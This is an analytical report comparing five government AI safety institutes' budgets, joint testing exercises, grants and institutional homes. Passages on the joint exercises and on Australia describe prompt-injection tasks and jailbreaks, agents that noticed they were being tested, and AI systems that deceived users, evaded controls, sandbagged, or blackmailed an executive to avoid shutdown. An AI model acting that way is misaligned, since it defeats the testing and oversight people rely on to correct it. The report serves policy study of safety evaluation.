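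The published budgets also leave out work that others pay for. The Australian institute studies risks from groups of interacting agents with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, and works on alignment with CSIRO, the national science agency. Australia's National AI Centre turns the institute's findings into advice for industry. Five Japanese research bodies contribute to their institute's work, and France relies entirely on such contributions. Countries can also join larger projects with small sums. Canada put C$1 million into the British-led fund for alignment research, roughly 4% of the total, which Japanese officials valued at around ¥3 billion.

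### Is Australia's budget too small?

Outsiders have argued most openly about the size of an institute's budget in Australia. The policy charity Good Ancestors surveyed 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy in late 2025. According to Failure First, 77% of them recommended at least A$25 million a year, more than three times what the government provided, and over half wanted more than A$50 million. The respondents know what the work costs, but many of them belong to the field that would receive the money, so they were likely to support higher spending.

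Weatherall compared the Australian figure with those for Britain, Singapore and OpenAI, and questioned whether it was enough, given the speed of AI development and the range of harms. She reported that participants at the AI Safety Forum in Sydney in July 2026 strongly supported a significantly larger budget.

*Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, asks for up to A$100 million a year for the Australian institute, about one dollar in every 7,350 of the federal budget. It argues that the British institute gets 16 times as much money as the Australian one and that developers therefore give it early access to new models, including Anthropic's Mythos. It also argues that a better-funded institute would attract testing and compliance businesses to Australia, which makes its case for safety spending partly a case for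 industrial policy.

The evidence that money brings access to AI models is mixed. The American institute had only about 30 staff and US$10 million in 2024, by the Cabinet Office's figures, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it early access. However, it belonged to the government of the country where both companies are based. The EU obtained an offer of access to Mythos with a safety unit of about 40 people, but it also has a large market. Japan's institute was among the poorest in the international network when it signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025. The memorandum covers exchanging information about evaluations, developing tools and benchmarks, and discussing trends in AI. Early access is not among the main items officials listed.

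Money probably matters after a memorandum is signed. A company may sign one with almost any friendly government, but it has little reason to share an unreleased model with a team that can't find anything its own testers missed. Britain's specialists give developers something useful in return. Japan's planners seem to have drawn this conclusion, since they want to build a proper evaluation environment and then use it to test new products from companies that have signed memorandums.

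Australian ministers do not appear to have answered the criticism directly. The closest statement came at the launch, before the survey results were out, when Tim Ayres said he wanted "a pragmatic approach to artificial intelligence" and called the institute an important part of it, according to the Australian government. At the Sydney forum, Charlton described the institute as a national testing capability and warned that powerful models "are already doing things their creators never intended: cheating, deceiving, going their own way". His government spends 19 US cents per person on the problem. He may not mean the warning, or he may think more money in Canberra would not help much, and the figures alone are not enough to tell which.

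The Japanese debate differs because the government itself accepts the criticism. METI called the institute's staff and budget weak, and the Cabinet Office compared them unfavourably with those of the British and American institutes in a document for ministers' advisers.

### Budgets under the break-even test

If a disaster caused a hypothetical loss of A$100 billion and an institute could prevent 0.1% of it, Australia's present budget would break even at a yearly chance of disaster of about 7.5%. The break-even chance would be 25% for the A$25 million that most of the specialists wanted and 100% for the A$100 million in the opinion piece.

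But someone who wants A$100 million for the institute doesn't have to believe anything so extreme. If the extra money brought early access to models and raised the share of risk removed to 1%, a 10% chance would be enough. The ministers and their critics may therefore disagree only about what an Australian institute could achieve.

The share of risk an institute removes may also rise in steps as its budget grows. Suppose that below about A$50 million a year an institute has too few specialists for developers to take it seriously, and removes almost none of the risk, while above that level it gets early access to models. A government should then spend either a great deal or almost nothing on testing. Australia's choice of A$7.45 million suggests that officials did not think in terms of such a threshold, or that they mainly wanted the institute for other purposes, such as advising regulators,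 tracking harms and taking part in the international network. The second explanation fits the institute's structure, since only one of its four teams tests models.

Japan offers a better test than Australia because its government changed the amount it was willing to spend. On safety grounds alone, the ¥8.4 billion increase between the two supplementary budgets is justified only if the extra reduction in risk is worth more than that. If the possible loss is ¥10 trillion and the increase lets the institute remove another 1% of the risk, the yearly chance of disaster has to exceed 8.4%. If it removes another 0.1%, the chance has to exceed 84%. Either the officials thought the danger was serious, or they expected the money to make the institute much more effective, or they counted benefits other than safety.

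METI counted other benefits too. It planned the new guides and benchmarks to make companies confident enough to use AI, and its stated goal was higher private investment. If ¥8.8 billion of public money encouraged several times as much private spending, the expansion could look worthwhile even to a minister who saw no chance of disaster. The staffing target doesn't show how alarmed the government was either, because Takaichi's figure of 200 came from Britain's headcount. The party committee had asked the government to use the British institute as its benchmark, and nobody had worked out how many people Japan needed.

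Japan and Canada spend far more on developing AI than on checking it. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *経済対策におけるＡＩ施策について（令和７年度 補正予算）* lists ¥438 billion for AI in the same supplementary budget as the ¥8.8 billion, which equals about 2% of that sum. Canada's C$50 million is also about 2% of the C$2.4 billion AI package that contained it.

The proportion is smaller still in Japan's main budget for fiscal 2026. The Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* gives a total of ¥502.7 billion for AI, up from ¥196.9 billion the year before, including ¥455.9 billion for developing AI and ¥1.1 billion for governance and reliability. The ¥1.1 billion understates the government's effort, because officials seem to have brought some of the money forward into the supplementary budget. In the earlier budget request, *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, ministries asked for ¥680 million for the institute and its partners to work on the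 security of AI agents, and the ¥1.1 billion has too little left after its two largest named items to include that sum.

The largest item in the 2026 budget, ¥387.3 billion, is the first instalment of up to ¥1 trillion over five years for a domestic AI model, which a group of companies led by SoftBank will develop. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that the aim is to rely less on American and Chinese technology and to strengthen Japanese manufacturing. Of the sums published by the five founders, this is the largest that indicates what a government expects of AI. It shows that ministers expect AI to matter enough to the economy that Japan must have its own. It doesn't show that they expect AI to surpass human experts, because a model that made factory robots somewhat more adaptable might repay the money.

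One document, the Japanese Cabinet Office's roadmap for the institute to fiscal 2028, charts growth to 60 and then 100 staff alongside two technological milestones. These are the use of AI agents in products and the "implementation" of "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The roadmap doesn't define AGI, and the Japanese term for general-purpose AI that appears beside it could also describe models that companies were already selling.

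If they meant AGI in the strong sense, they expected it within a few years and thought about 100 people, half as many as Britain already had, would be a suitable size for the institute by then. If they meant only general-purpose models, they forecast very little in the chart. They didn't base the number of staff on the technology they expected in either case, so an observer can't infer their forecast from the headcount.

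## What the institutes test and which research they fund

An institute's projects are better evidence of what worries its leaders than its published aims are, provided the leaders were free to choose the projects. An official can add a phrase to a mandate in a few minutes, but tests take months of scarce staff time. A small team that is busy all spring checking whether chatbots leak bank details can't also find out whether an agent would copy itself to another computer. Often, though, the leaders weren't free to choose, because testers without access to the strongest models have to study something else, and a research funder can only support the proposals it receives.

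The comparison below sorts projects by what would have to go wrong for harm to occur. The autonomy or loss of control category covers AI systems that depart from what the people in charge want, or whose behavior those people can't explain. Misuse covers people using AI to hack computers or make weapons, as well as attacks on AI systems. The present harms category covers all other harms, from biased decisions to fraud with cloned voices. A separate category holds projects that only improve testing methods and projects whose descriptions are too short to classify.

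A project does not count as loss of control just because it involves an AI agent. An agent that mistakenly emails a payroll file to the wrong person causes a present harm, but one that hides the email from its user is a small case of loss of control. A project that fits several categories counts as loss of control if that category applies, and otherwise as misuse if that applies. This makes the count lean towards finding concern about extreme risks.

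### Three joint testing exercises

Members of the international network have published three joint testing exercises. In the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), all three gave the model eight worked examples before asking it school mathematics problems, but Singapore measured 89.9% accuracy and the American institute 96.4%. The teams compared their code and found that their programs picked out the final answer differently and allowed answers of different lengths. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

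On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the British team scored the model at 73.3, the Singaporeans at 77.5 and the Americans, who had spent more time refining their instructions to the model, at 82.7. Two governments that differ by nine points on reading comprehension could also disagree about whether a model can help with a cyberattack. The exercise did not measure dangerous abilities, however. The members used mathematics and reading tests that they knew models had probably already mastered, because they wanted to practise testing together.

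The second exercise, in February 2025, covered ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. They translated 699 English prompts, in some cases only partly, into nine other languages. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, private information or plagiarism. Others were jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgments.

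Safeguards in the other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. The judge model was also sometimes unreliable. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that it disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The British institute led a separate part of the exercise on cybersecurity.

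The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. For the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Singapore led, members gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents worked with simulated tools, so they could not send real money or real emails. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe three situations:

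- The user asks for something criminal, such as a fake passport, and the agent should refuse.
- The user's request is innocent, but a file or website contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent should ignore it.
- The request is innocent but unclear or risky, as when two contacts have the same name. The agent should ask which one the user means.

The better model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%. The best of these results was lower than the lowest category score in the previous exercise, in which models only had to answer questions.

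These pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or could not operate its tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks ended in execution failures. There were also few tasks, so a difference of two percentage points came to about three tasks.

Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and on average they disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of tasks. They were usually too lenient. For example, when a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, the judge models classed the request as harmless. This problem is hardest for small institutes, because without reliable automatic judges their few staff have to read long records of what each agent did.

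Seah and colleagues also noticed agents that seemed to know their surroundings were not real, which is closer to loss of control. In English, this happened in at least two cases with one model and five with the other. One agent invented a false identity for an official application and then advised the user to use such simulations responsibly. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use. The members had not set out to measure this, and they thought unconvincing tools accounted for much of it.

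For the cybersecurity part, testers from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-source models on public collections of hacking tasks. They gave each agent ten attempts per task and varied one setting at a time, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. However, the agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have been too low. The testers advised checking in advance that every task is possible.

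None of the exercises was mainly about loss of control. Under the sorting rule, the first counts as methods work, and the second and third count as misuse work because they included hacking tests. This choice of topics is only weak evidence that members were unconcerned about loss of control, since they said they were developing methods, and ten governments could agree more easily on a fraud test than on a test for deception.

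### What each founder did in the exercises

Taking part in an exercise does not show that an institute can test a model, because many participants translated prompts or checked answers. Adan and colleagues went through the published reports and recorded what each member did. The five founders' roles in the second and third exercises were:

| Founder | Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
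|---|---|---|
| Japan | Co-led the language tests and ran its own in Japanese | Translated, and checked answers and other members' work |
| EU | Contributed to discussions and analysis | Ran hacking tests |
| Canada | Translated and checked answers in Cantonese and Farsi | Translated and checked answers in Farsi, and analysed hacking attempts |
| France | Contributed a hacking test and checked answers in French | Contributed tasks and ran a variation with a different model |
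| Australia | Ran its own tests in Mandarin | Ran hacking tests and checked answers |

Canada is the only founder with no record of running a model in any exercise. It is a rich country with some of the world's best-known AI researchers, so a lack of money or skill is unlikely to be the reason. Adan and colleagues point out that the documents can't show whether Canada chose this role or had no alternative. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than that of other members.

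Australia ran models in both exercises before it had an institute. For the language tests, it drew on researchers at Data61, the digital research arm of CSIRO, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Australia therefore already had some ability to test models, and the new institute gave the government a permanent place to use it.

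Adan and colleagues found no fourth joint exercise published by October 2026, more than a year after the third. Agents became far more capable over that period, but the network mostly published guidance on how to evaluate.

### What evaluators agree on

In the network's February 2026 statement, UK AISI listed eight points of agreement and five open questions. Members agreed that evaluators should decide an evaluation's purpose before designing it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report each evaluation separately. Members also agreed that evaluators should check the results for errors (for instance by reading transcripts), state how uncertain the results are, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, and consider different languages and cultures.

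Testers also have to decide how hard to try to bring out a model's abilities, a process specialists call elicitation. To learn how a model will perform in an ordinary office, a tester should use it as office workers would. To learn whether it could ever help with a cyberattack, the tester has to look for its best performance, with better instructions, more tools and repeated attempts. A dangerous model may look safe if it is tested only as office workers would use it.

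The open questions affect loss of control more directly. Members had not settled whether evaluations should start from a risk model, meaning an account of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. A risk model for hacking is easy to provide, since an AI that can break into a test network might also break into a hospital's. A risk model for loss of control has several uncertain steps. An AI that hides its reasoning in a test would also need to hide it in use, have a reason to, and avoid notice long enough to cause damage. Evaluators who leave out these steps can measure a worrying behavior without knowing how much risk it poses.

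Members had also not settled which measurements to prioritize when money is short, how much to publish about dangerous abilities, how flexible to make report templates, and how to test a whole product rather than just the model inside it. NIST (2026), the American institute's parent agency, described the agreement more cautiously, calling it a "preliminary consensus" and saying the institute would continue to advocate for US interests.

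The guide that members completed in July 2026 is narrower still. NAAIMES (2026), as the network is now abbreviated, wrote it for independent evaluators who help businesses and governments decide how to adopt AI. It covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and keeping proper logs. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) explains that the guide concerns tests that a program, often another model, can score without direct human judgement. Such tests are useful for comparing products but less suited to long-running agents, as the third joint exercise had shown.

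Canada and France each addressed one of the open questions. The Canadian CAISI argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that would help an attacker, such as material from tests on chemical or biological weapons. France's INESIA advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first who will use the result and what finding would change the decision, then to start with quick tests and go deeper only if these give a reason to. Both recommendations would make sense whether AI improved quickly or slowly.

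### Canada's research grants

The Canadian institute's main tool is research funding, which leaves many of the choices to academics. In June 2025 it announced its first ten projects, each receiving C$100,000 through CIFAR, enough to employ a junior researcher for a year or two. infonews.ca's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* describes several of them, including one led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, on the hidden reasons behind large language models' decisions.

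Such a model can give a fluent explanation that doesn't reveal what led to its answer. A recruitment assistant might give lack of experience as its reason for rejecting an applicant when it had reacted to the applicant's name. If a more capable agent's stated reasons did not match its real ones, a supervisor could even approve a plan that no human would want. Bengio's project belongs under loss of control for that reason, and so does one on aligning AI with human values.

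Two other projects concern present harms. One is a tool to detect foreign interference, and the other studies models that memorise private information from their training data. The remaining six are hard to classify from their published descriptions. Some deal with AI-assisted coding or agents, and one involves chemistry laboratories that AI runs with little human help. The chemistry project could be about accidents, such as robots spilling acid, or about an AI system choosing experiments that nobody approved.

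The largest clear commitment to research on loss of control came on 30 July 2025, when the Government of Canada (2025) announced that the institute would contribute C$1 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that the British institute leads. The project had C$29 million from governments, companies and charities, including Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. It offers researchers grants of up to C$1.8 million, computing power and access to private investment. It aims to keep advanced systems transparent, predictable and responsive to human oversight.

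Canada spent as much on this one contribution as on its first ten projects combined. The contribution also made financial sense for a small institute, because a Canadian team that won the largest grant would receive more than Canada had paid in. A government could join for that reason even if it thought loss of control unlikely.

The larger awards later in 2025 went to research on present harms. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada reports that CIFAR launched two longer collaborations in November, one on AI-made content in the justice system and one on AI models that treat speakers of minority dialects unfairly. The institute had also started 13 projects at the National Research Council, on subjects including deepfake detection, safe robots, autonomous agents and benchmarks. Canada and Australia jointly lead the network's research on AI-made content.

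The two rounds served different purposes, so the move from Bengio's project to court evidence and dialects doesn't necessarily show a loss of interest in extreme risks. CIFAR used the small grants for risky ideas and the collaborations for longer work by teams. Court evidence suits a team of lawyers and engineers, who can agree at the start on what a good result would look like, but nobody yet knows what a complete solution to hidden reasoning would be.

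### Japan's guides and tools

The Japan AI Safety Institute mostly produces materials that companies can use. In its annual report, it lists nine pieces of work on evaluation, including a guide to evaluation and a guide to red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a system misbehave. In March 2025 staff added detailed procedures and a sample report from a trial on a prototype system, so that companies could follow the method without inventing their own.

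The institute turned both guides into software, which it released free with its source code in September 2025. The tool supplies test questions and a way to score the results, which a business that sells an AI system may lack even if it knows it should check for toxic answers. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements. The institute's other publications cover known attacks on AI systems, data quality, accident response, and the effects of AI on society.

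More than 30 organisations take part in a Japan AI Safety Institute working group, whose four branches cover healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (the formal checking of a product against a standard). The institute's staff also help to write international standards. The institute says that guidelines and results from experts in a field should make society more willing to accept AI in that field.

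This work fits the institute's mandate closely. Nearly all of it would be useful even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, since hospitals would still need reliable diagnostic software. The exception is the part of the July 2026 evaluation guide on stopping agents that depart from their users' goals. The institute plans to test frontier models but has not yet done so. Its staff note that the British and American institutes already work with companies to evaluate models, and that Japan needs to explore such cooperation.

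### Australia's first projects

Australian officials had planned to have in-house frontier testing running by 30 April 2026. The institute began operating on 2 June, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. Its testing seems to have started soon afterwards. Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young reported in July, in *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded in Australia*, that government agencies had begun testing powerful AI models and had launched two research projects. The institute does not appear to have published results for any named model, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the tests are or whether they cover models before release.

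Both research projects concern autonomy or loss of control. The Australian institute is working with the Gradient Institute to study what happens when several AI agents interact. For example, if two shops let agents set their prices and each agent watches the other's prices, the agents might settle on high prices without being told to collude. Testing either agent alone would not reveal this. Weatherall describes the general problem as unpredictable risks that arise when agents interact without supervision.

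The other project, with CSIRO, is on alignment. Weatherall says it matters because, in experiments, AI systems have deceived users, avoided controls or deliberately done badly when they detected a test. The institute's head, Kate Conroy, plans to work on frontier risks as well as harms that already affect Australians, particularly the most vulnerable.

The choice of projects matches what ministers were saying in public. In *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton told the audience in Sydney that the defining question of AI safety is "whether humans remain in control of what AI does". A speech alone is weak evidence of priorities, but the institute had few staff and little money when it chose its first two projects, and it could have picked scams and deepfakes, which many voters would have understood better. The projects are therefore fairly good evidence that its leaders take loss of control seriously.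 They are weaker evidence of a forecast about future models, because by mid-2026 researchers had already observed deception in tests of existing ones.

### French and European work

France has carried out many evaluations, but most are of a different kind. LNE, the national testing laboratory, reported in February 2025 that it had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, including language, image and robotics systems. Nearly all of that work predates INESIA, so it shows what France could already do but very little about what INESIA's founders expected.

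The agent exercise is better evidence of France's current skill at testing models. INESIA's staff noticed that the judge model had to work out whether each task was malicious, although the testers already knew. They wrote simpler instructions, added a question about whether the agent's tools had worked, and ran all the tests on a model they hosted themselves. They can therefore test an open-weight model without a developer's help, but testing a closed model requires access as well as skill.

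The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the EU AI Office was one of only three network members to run the hacking tests. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for outside technical help with AI safety, worth about €9 million and divided into six lots. Four lots match the risks that developers who signed the Code of Practice must always assess, including loss of control. The other two cover wider social risks and software for testing agents.

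The European Commission needs ways to check developers' assessments, so it had a practical reason to fund research on loss of control, regardless of how likely its officials thought loss of control was. EU law led to the research programme, whereas no law in Canada or Australia required anyone to study the subject.

### Who can test the strongest models

For contrast, the British institute, UK AISI, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December, covering OpenAI's newest models. The testers built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, had security specialists review its design, and did not plant a way in. Both Astra models found one by themselves. The testers used versions with the safeguards against hacking switched off, which ordinary customers can't get.

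None of the five founders has published a comparable test of a current leading model. The EU AI Office is closest to being able to run one, because its staff have run hacking tests and it has legal powers to obtain access to models. Australia has begun testing and has a memorandum with Britain. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the two countries will share expertise on emerging capabilities and testing practice and do joint research.

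France can run only the models it can download, which excludes the strongest American ones. Japan ran tests in its own language in 2025 but depended on partners and contractors for much of its technical work. Canada relies most on others. Its institute has an agreement with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, to work together on research and testing, but Cohere's models are not among the most capable.

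An institute that can't test a leading model has to rely on other people's findings about what the model can do. Its staff may read in a British report that a model can break into a well-defended network, but they can't find out how it would perform against a Japanese hospital's systems or with instructions in French.

### How much of the work concerns loss of control

The table counts projects with a separate public description. Canada's 13 are the first ten grants, the two later collaborations and the contribution to the Alignment Project. Japan's nine are the evaluation projects in its annual report.

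| Body | Autonomy or loss of control | Misuse | Present harms | Methods, or too little detail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| Japan | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Joint exercises | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 6 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 27 |

Six of the 27 projects, or 22%, clearly concern autonomy or loss of control. If all six unclear Canadian grants did too, the share would be 44%. The table leaves out the 13 projects at Canada's National Research Council because the government has published only their general subjects. It also leaves out LNE's routine evaluations, which would far outnumber the other projects, and the EU tender, which covers only planned work. Counting the tender's six lots would change the share to 7 in 33, or 21%.

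The count gives a Japanese leaflet the same weight as a C$1 million contribution. The Canadian result is different when measured by money. The first ten grants and the contribution to the Alignment Project totalled C$2 million, of which at least C$1.2 million (60%) went to research on loss of control. That sum is still small compared with the roughly C$27 million that CIFAR has to spend over five years.

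Ranking the founders by their institutes' work gives a different order from ranking them by their mandates. Australia's mandate refers to frontier models but not to losing control of them, yet the institute's first two research projects are both about AI systems that behave in ways people did not intend. The mandate's wording alone understates how much this subject worried the institute. In Japan the mandate and the work agree, and in the EU the tender follows the law almost item by item.

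Australia and Canada are harder to compare because they chose their projects at different times. Australia chose its projects in 2026, when agents were already on sale and had begun to cause trouble. Canada funded Bengio's project and joined the Alignment Project in mid-2025, when the agents in the joint exercise were still failing simple tasks, so its choices required more foresight. But much of that foresight came from the researchers who proposed the work and from the British institute, which had designed the Alignment Project before Canada joined.

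## Host ministries and the aim of promoting AI use

A minister who wants companies to use more AI, and sees that the public distrusts it, has a reason to found a safety institute even if AI never improves again. This motive is the main alternative to the idea that the five bodies reflect what their founders expected of AI. If it explains the bodies, they should sit in ministries responsible for industry, their founding texts should emphasize public confidence, and their staff should mostly do work that helps companies sell AI.

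### Where each body sits

| Founder | Legal form | Host | Who is above the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Office within a public agency | Information-technology Promotion Agency | METI, with strategy set by a headquarters under the prime minister |
| Canada | Government office, with research by two other bodies | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Minister of artificial intelligence |
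| France | Partnership of four existing organisations | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the Directorate General for Enterprise | Prime minister and economy minister |
| Australia | Branch of a department | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Industry minister and an assistant minister |
| EU | Part of a directorate-general | The Commission's digital directorate | European Commission |

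Japan's arrangement involves the most government bodies. The host agency runs national examinations for IT engineers and publishes security advice for companies. METI, the Cabinet Office and the agency announced the institute in 2024, but the Japan AI Safety Institute now lists ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations as joint founders. Since September 2025, an AI Strategic Headquarters, headed by the prime minister and including every other minister, has directed AI policy as a whole. The prime minister's direct role may be why Takaichi herself announced the target of 200 staff.

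In Canada, the department leads the institute but leaves most of the research to the National Research Council, the government's own research agency, and CIFAR, which is outside the government. CIFAR already ran the national AI strategy, according to *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024). Some of CIFAR's C$27 million helps AI institutes in Edmonton, Toronto and Montreal hire scientists to work on safety.

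Australia's institute has the lowest rank of the five. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources made it a branch of its Technology and Digital Policy Division and planned to recruit a head at Band 1, the most junior of the three senior executive grades. Other parts of government lead on larger questions. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the review after the OpenAI agent's break-in, and its *Terms of Reference* (September 2026) list the institute as one of four bodies the department would work with. The same department is to house a new Office of AI that will coordinate the design of national AI standards, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

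The EU's AI Office is not a separate legal entity either, and the Commission takes formal decisions such as whether to fine a company. But the office has far more power than the other four bodies, so a body can rank low within an organisation and still have an important role.

Four of the five host ministries deal with industry, innovation or digital policy, as the rival explanation predicts. But Britain also put its institute in a department for science, innovation and technology, and that institute's testing areas included loss of control from the start. The American institute sits in a standards agency of the Commerce Department. Founders who copied either model would have chosen an economic ministry whatever they expected of AI, so the choice is weak evidence that they expected little.

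### Trust as a reason for safety work

In official texts, all five founders link AI safety to AI use. Hemmadi reports that at the Canadian launch, Champagne said users "need to feel that this new technology is safe and secure". He expected trust to encourage adoption and adoption to raise productivity. The Canadian AI Safety Institute still describes safe and trusted AI as "paving the way for the responsible adoption of AI and for innovation".

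French officials made the same link. InDiplomacy, which carried a foreign ministry notice on the launch, quotes the minister Clara Chappaz as saying that the institute would help "build trust" and let everyone use AI with confidence. The government dossier *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* also gives the institute's purpose as creating trust. It covers INESIA under the theme of taming AI, just after a plan for "AI cafés" where citizens can discuss the technology.

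Australia's case is the best documented. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the National AI Plan of December 2025, argues that the country cannot "seize the innovation and economic opportunities of AI" unless people trust the technology. In its launch announcement, the government promised that the institute would "reinforce public confidence" in AI and in the bodies that govern it. The department's internal papers are consistent with an aim of promoting AI use. Officials noted that the announcement would coincide with an employers' event on the future of Australian industry. For the February 2026 update on the institute, they consulted the department's information technology division and the National AI Centre, which helps businesses adopt AI.

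Japan's government linked AI safety to competitiveness in its 2024 innovation strategy, where one of three measures was "enhancing competitiveness and ensuring safety and security in the AI field". The law firm Hogan Lovells describes Japan's institute as supporting an "adoption-first approach" by building trust through technical checks. Under Article 1 of the EU's AI Act, one purpose of the law is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The same law requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks.

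The desire for adoption is therefore real in all five cases, but it is compatible with any expectation about capability. Suppose V is the yearly value of AI to a country, u is the share by which an institute's reassurance increases that value, and S is the institute's yearly cost. As a tool for promoting adoption, the institute is worth its cost if

u × V > S

If S is A$7.45 million and V is an invented A$10 billion, reassurance has to raise the value of AI by about 0.075% to cover S. If ministers expect AI to become capable enough to be worth A$100 billion a year, the required increase falls to about 0.0075%. The adoption motive therefore grows stronger as expected capability rises. A government that expected AI to do most office work within a few years would have more reason to worry about public trust than one that expected only small improvements in tools such as spellcheckers.

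Charlton combined the two ideas in his speech to the Sydney forum. He called safety "the enabler" of AI and said that no country would win the AI race with technology its own citizens did not trust. He also separated familiar harms, such as a faulty medical app, from frontier risks. He said governments have to address frontier risks before the evidence is complete, because by then it may be too late. He put misalignment "above all" the other frontier risks, and described an experiment in which an AI agent that was about to be shut down blackmailed an executive in 96% of trials. His choice of example suggests that he wanted to do more than reassure the public.

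The institutes' work is better evidence for choosing between the explanations than their founders' statements about trust. A body whose only purpose was to encourage adoption would test the things customers ask about. Melika Carroll of the Canadian AI company Cohere recommended this shortly before Canada's institute launched, telling Hemmadi that it should focus on "real-world risk and applications" and that startups would be more willing to submit their products to tests of privacy, security and bias. Japan's free testing tools and guides for companies come close to what she recommended.

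Canada followed her advice only in part. Elissa Strome, who runs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, said the research programme would study bias and disinformation because they were urgent, but that the institute "can't ignore" the existential risks AI may pose. CIFAR then funded both kinds of work. One grant went to research on whether a model hides the reasons for its decisions, which is of little use to a Canadian retailer choosing a chatbot. The aim of promoting adoption therefore does not explain that grant, nor does it explain the Australian institute's work on alignment. It explains Japan's early work well, along with the timing and tone of several launches, but leaves much of what Canada and Australia chose to study unexplained.

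### Links to cyber and intelligence agencies

Intelligence and cyber agencies matter to the comparison because they may hold a government's most serious assessments of AI. The clearest case is Australia, whose AI Safety Institute lists the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, among its technical partners. The institute also works with the wider intelligence community. But the Department of Home Affairs leads national security policy for AI, and has coordinated a group of agencies on AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms.

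The National AI Plan also divides the work by how advanced the AI is. The institute will help build international understanding of AI risks and safety, while national security agencies work with foreign partners on emerging threats, "such as the future prospect" of AGI. The five governments rarely refer to AGI in official texts, and here the task went to agencies that publish little. The plan shows that Australian officials had considered AGI at least enough to decide who should deal with it, though the institute's mandate gives no sign of this. The plan contains no date for AGI's arrival and no estimate of how likely it is.

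Australia's strongest public statement on capability also comes from security policy. *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, advice to the whole government under the Protective Security Policy Framework, describes frontier models as "an anticipated step change in capability". It warns agencies of a "vulnerability storm" because such models make known weaknesses and outdated systems more dangerous. This expectation is about hacking rather than intelligence in general, but it is more definite than anything in the institute's mandate.

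Canada's equivalent agency is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's electronic intelligence service. The institute's description of who leads it and does its research includes the department, the National Research Council and CIFAR, but not the centre. Hemmadi reports that the National Research Council would deal with policy issues such as cybersecurity. The centre may still advise the institute informally or take part in classified projects, and outsiders could not easily find out.

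Japan's defence ministry adopted its own AI policy in July 2024 and has its own guideline for research on weapons and other defence systems that use AI. The Japanese institute's growth plan includes only three officials for AI security and national security. In the EU, the treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for defence or national security. The AI Office therefore could not become a security agency, although it examines whether commercial models could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

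Secrecy weakens any inference from what the institutes do not mention. Suppose again that 20 of 100 governments expect very powerful AI, and that six of those 20 and four of the other 80 make the costly commitment of setting up a testing laboratory. If every laboratory is public, the chance that a government without one expects very powerful AI is 14 in 90, or about 16%, down from 20%. If three of the six keep their laboratories secret, the chance for a government with no visible laboratory is 17 in 93, or about 18%. That is so close to 20% that the lack of a public laboratory is almost no evidence of what a government expects.

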